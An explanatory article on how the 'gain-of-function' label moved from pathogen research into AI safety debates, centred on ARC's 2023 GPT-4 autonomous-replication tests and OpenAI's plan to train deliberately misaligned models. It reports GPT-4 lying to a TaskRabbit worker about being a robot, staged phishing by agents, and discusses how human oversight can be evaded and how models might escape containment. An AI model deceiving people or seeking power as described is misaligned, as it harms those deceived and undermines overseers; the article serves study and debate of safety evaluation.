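# The "gain-of-function" label in AI safety debates since 2023

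## What is gain-of-function research, and how did the term reach AI?

Gain-of-function research is biological research that gives an organism a new function or strengthens one it already has. In public debate the phrase usually refers more narrowly to laboratory work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent in order to study it. Since 2023, critics have also applied the phrase to experiments in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, and some safety researchers have applied it to their own work. These experiments include tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help, and studies in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave.

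In both biology and AI, some researchers produce or provoke something dangerous under supervision, hoping to be better prepared for it later. Whether the similarity goes further depends on which biological work and which AI work a speaker has in mind.

### The term in biology

*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, starts from a broad definition copied from Wikipedia. The definition covers research that genetically alters an organism in a way that may enhance the functions of its gene products. The example is influenza B, which infects only humans and harbour seals. Introducing a mutation that let the virus infect rabbits would be a gain-of-function experiment, because the virus could not do that before. The experiment might show which parts of the genome determine the virus's hosts, and so how to design a drug that blocks those parts.

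The best-known example of gain-of-function research in the narrower sense is work on H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans.

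Defenders of the ferret work argued that it showed which mutations to watch for in the wild. Opponents answered that a leak could start the pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, flu researchers suspended such experiments for about a year, and the journals eventually published both papers in 2012. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. The experiments still provoke strong feelings. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson says that Fouchier and Kawaoka turned bird flu into a new human pathogen. But the experiments showed spread among ferrets, and nobody tested the viruses on people.

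COVID-19 then moved the phrase from science policy into party politics. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. US intelligence agencies have reached no definitive conclusion, according to Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026). Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, written for a newsletter that favours the laboratory account, quotes an intelligence memo from January 2025. In that memo, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a research-related incident, the CIA with low confidence, while four other agencies leaned towards contact with an animal. Even a proven leak would not settle whether gain-of-function work was to blame, since a virus collected in the wild can also escape from a laboratory. According to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة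 عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, nearly all the US agencies judged in an assessment declassified in 2023 that the virus was probably not genetically engineered. Amid this dispute, the Trump administration issued a policy in July 2026 that the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called the first explicit prohibition, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and leaves privately funded work to later legislation. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that might fall under the ban stay paused until the agency sets its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of pending changes, still listed those rules as awaited in late November 2026.

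What exactly the ban covers is harder to say than its name suggests. An NIH notice of June 2025, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity or transmissibility. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) casts a wider net, with two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

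- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The influenza B experiment would meet the first condition, since it changes the virus's hosts. Whether it would meet the second depends on a judgement about what a flu strain that infects rabbits might do outside the laboratory. A substantial risk of a listed outcome is enough, even if nobody intends it. Work that only might lead to such an outcome can still receive funding after an independent body has reviewed a plan to keep the experiment from producing it. This category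 covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", not those that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Biologists disagree about whether this line is usable. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the wording is too vague and will complicate the rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the categories, which it expects to impede work on infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Wain-Hobson, by contrast,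 welcomes case-by-case review of the grey zones, arguing that no list could anticipate everything biologists will try. The phrase therefore came to AI without a precise meaning, and biologists are still arguing over its boundary fifteen years after the ferret experiments.

The ban does not cover AI experiments either. The U.S. Government policy applies to biological agents and exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design novel agents, unless a foreign entity on a list of concern takes part. Anyone who calls an experiment on a language model gain-of-function research is drawing an analogy and has to show where it holds.

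### The AI terms

Most of the disputed experiments concern large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then adapt them to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Deployment means making a model available to users outside its developer. Before deployment, the developer or an outside group may run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer, regardless of whether it tends to do so.

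A model may fail such a test despite having the ability, because the tester worded the request badly or withheld a tool that a real attacker would supply. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out an ability the model may already have. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

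A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. This is separate from how capable it is, so both weak and strong models can be misaligned or well behaved. Researchers who want to study misalignment without waiting for it to appear can build a model organism of misalignment, which is a model deliberately made to show a particular kind of misalignment. This term also comes from biology, where model organisms are species, such as fruit flies and mice, that biologists use to study processes that would be slow, costly or unethical to study in people.

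### Three activities under one label

These terms let us distinguish three activities in AI that people have labeled "gain-of-function."

One is testing for an ability that a model may already have. A tester puts a finished model in an isolated practice network, asks it to break into a server there, and records how far it gets. If the tester uses only prompts and tools, the test does not change the model's weights. The closest biological counterpart would be exposing ferrets to an unaltered virus from a wild bird to see whether it spreads, which measures a function without adding one. The danger is what the model might do during the test, so safety depends on containment, the measures that keep an experiment's effects inside the laboratory or test environment. The GPT-4 tests of 2023 were of this kind.

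Training a dangerous ability or disposition into a model is much closer to the altered bird flu, because it creates a harmful trait that was not there before. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a small model on conversations in which an assistant falsely claims to have finished its work, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the habit. The danger depends on what else the model can do, so a deceptive model that can barely write a paragraph is not as dangerous as a pandemic strain.

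In its broadest use, the label covers any work that makes AI more capable. For example, a company might train a larger model to write better programs, and the model also becomes better at finding security holes in other people's programs. Because this harmful ability is a by-product and was not created for study, the justification virologists give for their experiments, that they provide advance knowledge of a threat, need not apply. Criticism that uses the label this broadly is aimed at the whole AI industry, and safety researchers are only a small part of its target.

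Elicitation blurs the line between testing and training. A tester who wants to know the most a model could do may fine-tune it on worked examples of hacking exercises. If the model then succeeds, the training may have uncovered an ability it already had or taught it a new one, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. A critic can fairly ask whether such an evaluation has left behind a more dangerous model than it started with, a concern that hardly applies to a test that used only prompts.

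### Early attempts at a definition

In two forum posts, people tried applying the phrase to AI before its meaning there was settled, and neither author used it as an accusation. The LessWrong question dates from 2022 at the earliest, since one reply uses the example of Gato, a general-purpose model that DeepMind announced in May of that year. The question's author, "highly uncertain and fairly confused" by their own account, asked whether people's intuitions about altered pathogens should carry over to some kinds of AI research, including safety research.

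*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* split what AI systems can do into two classes. "AI capabilities" were abilities that people want, such as recognising a cat in a picture or knowing how to cure cancer, even if a system might also use them in unwelcome ways. "Gain of function" covered things AI systems might do that "no sane person wants them to do". The example was knowing whether they are deployed in the real world, since a system that could tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. The article acknowledged that the two classes overlap. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, could belong to either, depending on how seriously one takes the risk from AI.

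The concession is more serious than the author allowed, because a criterion based on what people want sorts abilities by popularity, and many of the most dangerous ones have respectable uses. One commenter unintentionally gave an example. The commenter argued that gain of function in biology refers to specific functions such as pathogenesis, transmissibility and host range, and does not cover a bacterium that acquires the ability to make insulin. (The Wikipedia wording is looser, since it names those functions only as things the research may include.) The parallel step in AI would be to decide which functions are dangerous to develop, and the commenter's example was training Gato to find zero-day exploits, which are ways into software through flaws its makers do not yet know about. But plenty of sane people want that ability, including security teams who look for such flaws to repair them,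 so it would count as an ordinary capability under the question's own test.

According to another reply, all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and the important question is how dangerous the gained function is. This is useless as a definition because it excludes nothing, but it sensibly focuses on danger. Together, the two replies roughly matched the structure of the US government's later policy on pathogens, which combined a list of worrying functions with a judgement about consequences. Nobody in the exchange drew up such a list for AI.

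The question's author was more interested in a practical problem. If safety researchers may not create dangerous abilities, they cannot test a proposed safeguard and must get everything right the first time it matters. The author used "ascension kit", a term from the computer game NetHack, for the set of abilities that would let a model disempower humanity. A detector for such a kit would need testing, which would seem to require building parts of the kit. The post suggested modest precautions. Researchers might restrict such work to very simple systems, such as programs that move about a grid, and treat anything that uses natural language as suspect. They might also think twice before posting their code in public. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, learned from code on that site and could spread fragments of theirs into other projects, which is the closest the post comes to describing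 a laboratory leak.

A LessWrong user called Darcy addressed the comparison of risks directly in *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a short post of uncertain date. Darcy warned that the post was thinking aloud and not yet a view Darcy endorsed. It proposed training today's systems to exhibit the failures that safety researchers had so far only hypothesised. The main example was gradient hacking, in which a model behaves during training in ways that steer how the training changes it. Darcy imagined producing a "Gradient Hacker Enzyme", a piece of a neural network that does this and that someone could insert into other networks.

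Darcy saw two benefits in such experiments. They would give some evidence of how the failures arise in practice, though only a lower bound, because the researchers would be training for the failure on purpose and ordinary developers would not. A concrete finding, such as the chance that a model of a certain size trained on a certain kind of data becomes a gradient hacker, might also make it easier to argue for regulation. The first benefit is more doubtful. Producing a failure on purpose proves that it is possible, but the probability Darcy hoped to give regulators would have to come from training runs in which nobody was aiming for the failure.

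Darcy thought deliberate misuse was a greater concern in AI than in biology. Once the enzyme was published, a malicious actor could add it to an otherwise harmless training run and get a misaligned model at a fraction of the cost. Laboratories in both fields seemed about equally tempted to take risks for money or academic credit. Accidents looked less likely in AI. A researcher can unknowingly carry a virus out of a laboratory, but the enzyme would have no effect until someone deliberately replaced part of another network with it.

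The reasoning about accidents is sound for the inert component Darcy described, but not for a complete model that can run code and reach a network. Such a model can have effects outside the laboratory without anyone stealing or installing it. Darcy also leaves out a less dramatic kind of accident, in which a colleague mistakes the altered model for an ordinary one and builds on it.

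## Why were the GPT-4 autonomous-replication tests compared to gain-of-function research?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit run by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team, wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself to new machines and obtain the resources to keep running without human help. Her team told the model to seek power and gave it some tools for doing so. Readers who learned of this from OpenAI's release documents disagreed about whether it was a sensible safety check or a reckless one, and some compared it to gain-of-function research.

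### What ARC did

In its prompt, ARC told GPT-4 that it was running on a cloud server, a rented machine accessed over the internet, and explained which commands it could use. The model could run code on the server, give tasks to new copies of itself, use a web browser and reason in writing before acting. ARC also wrote that the model had the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. In a footnote to the system card, the safety document released with GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) added that the model had a small amount of money and an account with a language model API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model on its developer's servers.

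ARC first asked GPT-4 for plans, both for the whole task and for parts of it such as earning money, and judged whether they could plausibly work. It then tested the individual steps that the plans required, such as using the money in a crypto wallet to rent and set up a new server. Throughout, a researcher ran GPT-4's commands on a real server and added the output to the prompt, and the model then wrote its next command. A person also handled web browsing, because ARC had no good tool for it. Barnes recalled in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that the model would ask its "browser" to describe or click on something and a human would do so.

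OpenAI had not given ARC the ability to fine-tune the model. ARC instead looked for mistakes that it thought fine-tuning could remove and corrected them by hand, to see whether the model would then succeed or fail in some new way. Sometimes ARC had the model propose several options and picked the most promising. These forms of elicitation made it harder to blame the model's failures on prompting alone, but they did not change its weights.

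ARC staged the most harmful steps. When GPT-4 tried phishing (tricking someone by email into giving up a password), the targets were people who had agreed to take part or ARC employees playing a role. For some illegal or dangerous steps, the researchers told the model that it had succeeded. They might say it had obtained someone's identity, for example, and then watch whether it took a sensible next step.

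The tests involved one person outside ARC who did not know about them, a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 messaged the worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher copied the messages between GPT-4 and the worker and could have taken over the conversation.

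OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". It added that ARC had not tested the version released to the public, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI said these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

Later in 2023, ARC's team published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues. They built four agents, each a language model connected to a program that let it take actions, and gave them twelve tasks. Three agents used GPT-4, one of them a pre-release version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, an agent built on the released GPT-4 tried to phish a Harvard student who had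 consented to the test. It researched someone else with the same name, wrote a fairly plausible invitation, produced an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but that the results could not rule out that agents would be able to in the near future.

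### Who used the label

OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning. In the main LessWrong discussion of the model's release, a commenter replied that the fine-tuning, which ARC had not yet done, "sounds like early stages of gain of function research".

Christiano seems to have been answering this concern when he wrote that ARC needed to handle the risk from "gain-of-function-like research" carefully. He expected the issue to become more important with more intelligent models, and "if we pursue riskier approaches like fine-tuning". He did not dispute the comparison, and both he and the commenter thought it began to apply with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is reasonably similar to gain-of-function research in biology because, unlike ARC's prompt, it could have left behind a more dangerous model.

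The critics who called for such a step and those who feared it were therefore both responding to ARC's lack of fine-tuning access. One reader thought this substantially undercut the test's validity, since other people might later fine-tune GPT-4 for the abilities ARC was looking for. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* had described the same problem with the "ascension kit", since building parts of one to test a detector seemed "obviously gain-of-function research".

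GPT-4 may have gained some of the tested abilities from OpenAI's own product training, independently of ARC's test. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more of the twelve tasks than the pre-release version. They offered this only as a possible example of fine-tuning increasing such abilities.

In a separate LessWrong thread about the ARC test alone, another commenter thought the test ARC had actually run was extremely risky and called it "the AI equivalent of gain of function research on biological viruses". The commenter objected to giving a model the tools to do massive harm and then watching what it did.

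A third commenter, replying to Christiano, used the phrase without hostility, as another name for the evaluations ARC might do in future. The comment listed ways in which this work could go wrong:

- calling a dangerous model safe
- choosing measures that raise the alarm too late to act
- raising so many false alarms that nobody believes a true one
- developing methods for making models more dangerous that then leak
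- using methods so weak that a malicious user could easily go much further
- failing to commit in advance to stopping

Easing one of the two worries about methods worsens the other, because an evaluator with stronger methods learns more about what an attacker could do but also has more to leak. Kinniment and colleagues did not publish their agents' code, which slightly reduced the risk of a leak, although they said the agents were simple and used publicly known techniques.

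The most persistent critic in the main thread used other comparisons: a new pathogen, computer malware, and a toddler with a loaded gun. This critic also mentioned recent tweets by Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and by an account called AIWaifu as "echoing this sentiment". The remark is second-hand evidence that both thought the tests were dangerous, but it doesn't show that either used the gain-of-function label.

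### The internet connection

A critic on LessWrong asked whether ARC had used air-gapped machines, which have no connection to any network. It had not, since the model's commands ran on a live cloud server and some of its messages reached a stranger. The critic clarified that they objected to this access, not to the instruction to do something frightening. Another LessWrong user, hazel, said ARC had "held the door open to see if it'd escape".

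ARC couldn't have used a fully isolated machine to test whether the model was able to rent a server or hire a worker, and it wanted to come as close as it could to what would happen if the model tried these things in earnest. It relied on the researcher to stop anything dangerous instead. A defender in the thread said nothing bad could have happened, because an ARC employee would not have passed on a dangerous message.

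That reply is too strong. As the critic pointed out, a human check works only if the human understands what the model is trying to do, and a message could be part of a plan that the reader does not see. A commenter in the other thread gave the more concrete example of a model that writes elaborate code in the programming language Rust for a researcher who knows only Python. The code looks innocent, so the researcher runs it. The danger was small with GPT-4, given how badly it did at much easier tasks, but as models improved, they would become more dangerous and human checks would become less effective.

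The critic did misdescribe the replication test, though, by calling it a "self replication experiment on a cloud service". The defender correctly called this a plain factual error, because ARC had not let the model try to replicate itself on another server. OpenAI had contributed to the misunderstanding by writing in a footnote that ARC was investigating whether a program running on a cloud service could make money and set up copies of itself. In practice, ARC tested parts of that process under supervision, including installing an open-source language model on a new server.

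ARC did not have GPT-4's weights. If the model had managed to copy the program that ran it, the copy would still have had to send its requests to OpenAI, which could have cut it off. Such a copy would differ greatly from a virus, which needs only a host to spread. Some readers also blamed or credited ARC for an experiment in which GPT-4 looked for purchasable substitutes for a chemical compound, but a different team of outside testers ran it.

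ARC's later procedures were tighter in some respects. Kinniment and colleagues had an overseer check any action that would affect the outside world before it went ahead. They also ran the program controlling the agent outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the agent could alter. This separation mattered when the researchers asked the Claude agent to make sure that its controlling program would always restart after a failure. While testing its solution, the agent issued a command that would have shut itself down if the controlling program had been running inside the virtual machine.

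### The worker who did not know

The objection to involving unknowing people concerns both safety and consent. On safety, the defender reasonably argued that a model clever enough to manipulate ARC's staff into manipulating TaskRabbit workers would already have had better chances to escape. Thousands of people at OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies had been talking to GPT-4 for some time, many of them less cautiously than ARC, and some people at OpenAI had access to the weights.

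It doesn't address consent. The defender described those thousands as "unwitting human subjects". The critic rightly rejected that description for at least the OpenAI employees, who knew they were talking to a language model. The TaskRabbit worker asked directly whether they were talking to one and was lied to. The critic thought this was "at minimum" probably unethical. The defender said it was not, but gave no argument beyond the supervision.

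The harm was slight because the worker only solved a puzzle, and ARC said that a researcher would have stepped in if the model's instructions had seemed likely to upset anyone. But this was the one part of the test where ARC could easily have answered the objection by using people who had agreed to take part, as it did for phishing. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that in ARC's later tests they generally asked overseers to intercept any communication with real people. When one of their agents ran into a CAPTCHA, the overseer ended the browsing session.

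### Ebola in an airport

The critic thought that an unknown AI model should be handled much like a newly discovered strain of Ebola. To learn whether the strain could cause a pandemic, researchers would test it in a biosafety level 4 laboratory, which has the strictest containment, rather than spray it around an airport baggage check and wait.

The defender answered that ARC's tests were equivalent to testing in such a laboratory. When the critic objected that ARC had used cloud servers and uninformed people, the defender qualified the claim, saying "It's all relative". The defender's point was that GPT-4 was under looser control both before and after ARC had it, so testing it there was like moving a virus from a wet market to a level 4 laboratory.

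Taken literally, the laboratory comparison is wrong. A level 4 laboratory contains a pathogen with physical barriers that do not depend on a scientist correctly predicting its behavior. The relative version is more defensible, because the airport story leaves out OpenAI's plan to release GPT-4. In the second thread, someone who accepted the label for the sake of argument tried to account for that plan with an analogy in which the owners of a taco stand plan to put a virus in their tacos. They first give it to other researchers to see whether it is dangerous, which the commenter considered better than just serving it. A critic replied that, from the description of the tests, the other researchers seemed to have given the virus to another taco stand and watched to see whether everyone died.

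Events soon supported the defender's guess that dozens of GPT-4 users were already building programs to let it roam the web. Nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. A week later, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue goals through a series of actions. Around the same time, the psychologist Michal Kosinski said that he had asked GPT-4 whether it needed help escaping. By his account, it wrote code to run on his computer, and he ran it and passed back the errors for it to fix. He did this with no overseer and no instructions about which commands were safe.

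### The precedent

The critic did not believe that GPT-4 was dangerous, but worried that the same test could be "game over" with a later model, perhaps GPT-6. If evaluators got used to connecting each new model to the internet and asking it to seek power, the critic argued, they would eventually do this with a model that could succeed. The defender thought the tests set a great precedent, because the alternative at the time was to release models without testing for such abilities at all. The defender also expected ARC's security to improve as models became more dangerous.

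Each of them described a real precedent. Which one ARC set depended on whether its containment kept up with the models, and incidents during tests in 2026 made that question more pressing. In 2023, some of the improvements were still only promises. Christiano said that ARC would talk more publicly about how it weighed the risks and seek more outside opinions. In June, Barnes said that her team was forming a safety oversight board and would have to justify experiments to it before running them. She wanted a safeguard in case the team's judgement was unreasonable because "we're excited to play with the models or whatever".

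John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a test comes too late if it raises the alarm only when a model can do the whole task, because by then the developer has already trained a dangerous system and perhaps connected it to the internet. He wanted the threshold set somewhat below a full demonstration. Barnes similarly argued that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, and should then scale up in fairly small steps with checks along the way. This way, evaluators would test most models before they became dangerous, and would have less need to rely on containment that has never faced a serious escape attempt.

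### Was the test safer than the release?

Christiano's main defence was that ARC's evaluation was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than GPT-4's deployment, and that training GPT-5 was riskier still. In his view, people faced far more danger from underestimating a model and releasing it than from an accident during an evaluation. He suspected that careful work could make the ratio between these two risks "very extreme", but added that ARC would actually have to do that work.

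The argument that testing GPT-4 was less risky than releasing it is convincing. ARC ran a limited number of supervised trials without access to the weights, whereas the release let a vast number of people use a somewhat more capable version unsupervised. But the larger risk of release does not justify the smaller risk of testing. If OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 whatever ARC found, the test could only add to the danger from that model.

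What the test has to do is prevent more harm than it causes. For small probabilities, this condition can take the form of an inequality:

t < d × q × r

Here *t* is the chance that the test causes a catastrophe, and *d* is the chance that the release would cause one if nobody ran the test. If the release would cause a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the test detects the danger, and *r* is the chance that this finding leads the company to stop the release and avert the catastrophe. Dividing both sides by *d* gives t/d < q × r. The left side is Christiano's ratio. He gave good reasons to think it was tiny, but it has to be smaller than the chance that the test both detects the danger and leads the company to stop the release.

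Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The chances of catastrophe in the table are out of 100,000.

| Case | Test causes a catastrophe (t) | Release would cause one (d) | Test finds the danger (q) | Finding stops it (r) | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, responsive company | 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Good test, company that rarely stops | 1 | 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.5 |
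| Poor test, responsive company | 1 | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Good test, model not up for release | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

In the first three cases the test is a hundred times safer than the release, as Christiano's argument requires. It is clearly worth running only in the first, where it prevents 25 catastrophes for each one it causes. In the second and third it causes twice as many as it prevents. The company would have to act on at least 2 per cent of the warnings for a good test, at these risks, to prevent as many catastrophes as it causes.

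Arguing that GPT-4 was too weak to be dangerous doesn't help either side much, because it lowers the risk of both the test and the release, and the comparison between them changes little. Testing a harmless model is safe but prevents no harm, so any benefit has to come from what the testers learn for next time.

ARC wrote that if it had found these abilities in GPT-4 or Claude, it expected the companies to take immediate action to secure and contain their systems. Several commenters assumed the same. One cited a Reddit discussion as a sign that many people would have been concerned if ARC had advised against release, which could have put pressure on OpenAI. Another read the top replies there and found hardly anyone discussing what the evaluation meant.

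OpenAI made no public promise to follow ARC's advice, and its conduct gives mixed evidence about whether it would have done so. It sought the test and published the result with its limitations, but it then released a more capable version than ARC had examined. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI developers in dangerous ways. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not wait. This doesn't show that OpenAI would have ignored ARC, because a forecast about competition is much easier to set aside than a demonstration that a model can copy itself. The chance that OpenAI would have stopped was probably well above the 2 per cent in the example, though nobody can put a reliable figure on it.

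The argument that the tests would detect dangerous capabilities was weaker in March 2023, because ARC could not fine-tune the model, did not have the final version and needed a person to browse the web for it. A commenter writing from ARC's side said that the evaluations did not yet give convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities and were best seen as practice. On that view, they were useful mainly for improving later tests and getting companies used to them. This is a reasonable justification, but it differs from the claim that the test protected the public from GPT-4.

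The defender in the main thread put the chance of an AI catastrophe due to an ARC test going wrong at "far far far less than 1%", and the chance that ARC's testing "literally saves the world", for example by giving a warning that led companies to slow down, at more than 1%. If both bounds are right, a version of the inequality holds, because the testing is more likely to save the world than to cause a catastrophe. If "far far far less" means one in ten thousand, it is more than a hundred times as likely.

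But the second bound seems to cover all of ARC's future testing, not just the GPT-4 test, and it comes from someone who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 80 per cent. On that estimate, testing would have to remove only about one-eightieth of the risk to lower it by one percentage point. Someone who put the chance at 2 per cent would have to believe that ARC's testing could remove half of the risk. That person might still favour the tests, since people who see less danger from AI would normally see less danger from testing it, but could not use the defender's numbers to justify them.

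### Models that nobody is about to release

The defence relied heavily on OpenAI's plan to deploy GPT-4 soon. Without such a plan, the fourth row of the table may apply, in which the test does more harm than good despite being accurate and influential. For example, if a company is keeping a model on a secure system with few users, giving it to outside testers who connect it to the internet creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Arguing that a public release would be worse would not justify creating that danger.

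Barnes gave a partial reply when she said that deploying a model within a company, or to early customers, could be almost as risky as deploying it to everyone. If staff already let a model run code and use the internet, leaving it untested is not safe just because it has no public release date. A test at this stage may also have more influence, because a company can more easily hold back a product it has not yet announced. The argument for testing is therefore weaker when a model is more isolated, and a launch date is only a rough guide to how isolated it is.

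Fine-tuning a model to be better at replicating improves a tester's chance of finding a danger, but may also make an accident more likely. The tester cannot justify that added risk by pointing to what ordinary users are doing with the original model. Barnes acknowledged this in the same interview. She was less concerned about experiments that were not very dangerous compared with what everyone else was doing, but said that in some cases "we might be the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness".

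For those cases she proposed using harmless stand-ins. Suppose researchers want to know whether a company's safety training can remove deception from a model's hidden reasoning when the company sees only its visible answers. They could train the model to be deceptive and then hand it over to the company, or they could train it to make snide comments in its hidden reasoning and see whether the company's training removes those. The second experiment has the same structure but produces a rude model instead of a deceptive one.

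## Is deliberately training a misaligned model gain-of-function research?

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, OpenAI announced that it planned to train misaligned models on purpose. A new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The company promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step.

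Under this plan, OpenAI would first develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. It would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. In the last stage, it would train some models to be misaligned and check that its methods caught "the worst kinds of misalignments".

When a search finds nothing wrong with a new model, the model may be fine or the search may have missed a problem. Running the same search on a model known to be misaligned can help researchers tell which, because it shows whether the search detects misalignment that is there. OpenAI had reason to want such a check, having acknowledged in a footnote that future models might detect and undermine supervision during training.

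### The exchange on LessWrong

Much of the criticism of the plan was unrelated to misaligned models. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the resources but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. In LessWrong's discussion of the announcement, also titled *Introducing Superalignment*, a commenter wrote that the part about misaligned models "seems bad if they mean it". Another reader asked whether that part was a real quotation, and others pasted the sentence in reply.

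A supporter called the idea great and said that people in AI safety had been recommending it for a while. Without it, the supporter thought, researchers would keep developing safety methods that nobody was allowed to test. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* had raised the same difficulty. The supporter added that such training should not be done lightly.

Someone else then worried that humanity was dumb enough to create "gain of function for s-risks" and call it alignment research. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which many people who use the term consider worse than human extinction. Training a model to be sadistic to see whether a detector flags it would be an example of such gain-of-function work. Someone replied that they agreed this would be terrible.

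A third commenter asked what the difference was supposed to be. They allowed that people might be able to do gain-of-function research safely, but thought that trying to make a model more capable at a particular bad thing was "a pretty central example" of such research.

The commenter conceded much of the point, but argued that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would happen by default, whereas s-risks would not. If a misaligned system and a deliberately sadistic one were equally likely to escape from the laboratory, the commenter thought the risk would be tiny compared with the benefits of testing alignment methods, but huge compared with the benefits of testing defences against s-risks. The commenter considered creating novel pathogens a bad idea because they "probably won't appear at all if you don't create them". But if giant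 companies were already designing pathogens to kill as many people as possible and injecting them into the water supply, gain-of-function research would make sense as a desperate search for countermeasures.

That is a defence of some gain-of-function research, but it doesn't change whether the label applies. The critic was right to apply it, at least in the literal sense, because such training adds a harmful trait that the model lacked.

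The critic's word "capable" obscures a difference from biology, however. A model that starts lying after fine-tuning may already have been able to lie, so the researcher may have added the tendency without adding much ability. Bird flu has no such distinction between ability and tendency. This distinction is a reason to worry less about an experiment on a weak model, but the experiment still belongs in the gain-of-function category.

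### Would misalignment arise anyway?

The contrast with pathogens is too sharp, because nature also produces new ones. That is why defenders of the ferret experiments valued them as advance warning. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) treated natural spillover, in which a virus passes from animals to people, and laboratory accidents as two possible origins of a pandemic. A virologist can therefore also argue that the threat may arise anyway. This argument is weaker for an engineered strain with a combination of traits that nature is unlikely to produce, but that is a difference in probability.

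The commenter's claim that misalignment would arise "by default" was a forecast. A month after the announcement, researchers who wanted to do this kind of work wrote that there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the most worrying forms of misalignment. The commenter had assumed something the experiments were meant to investigate. The argument can survive this, because researchers can look for misalignment without being sure it will arise. The story about the water supply also exaggerates, since AI companies are not trying to build misaligned systems, but a fair chance that they will do so by mistake is enough for the argument.

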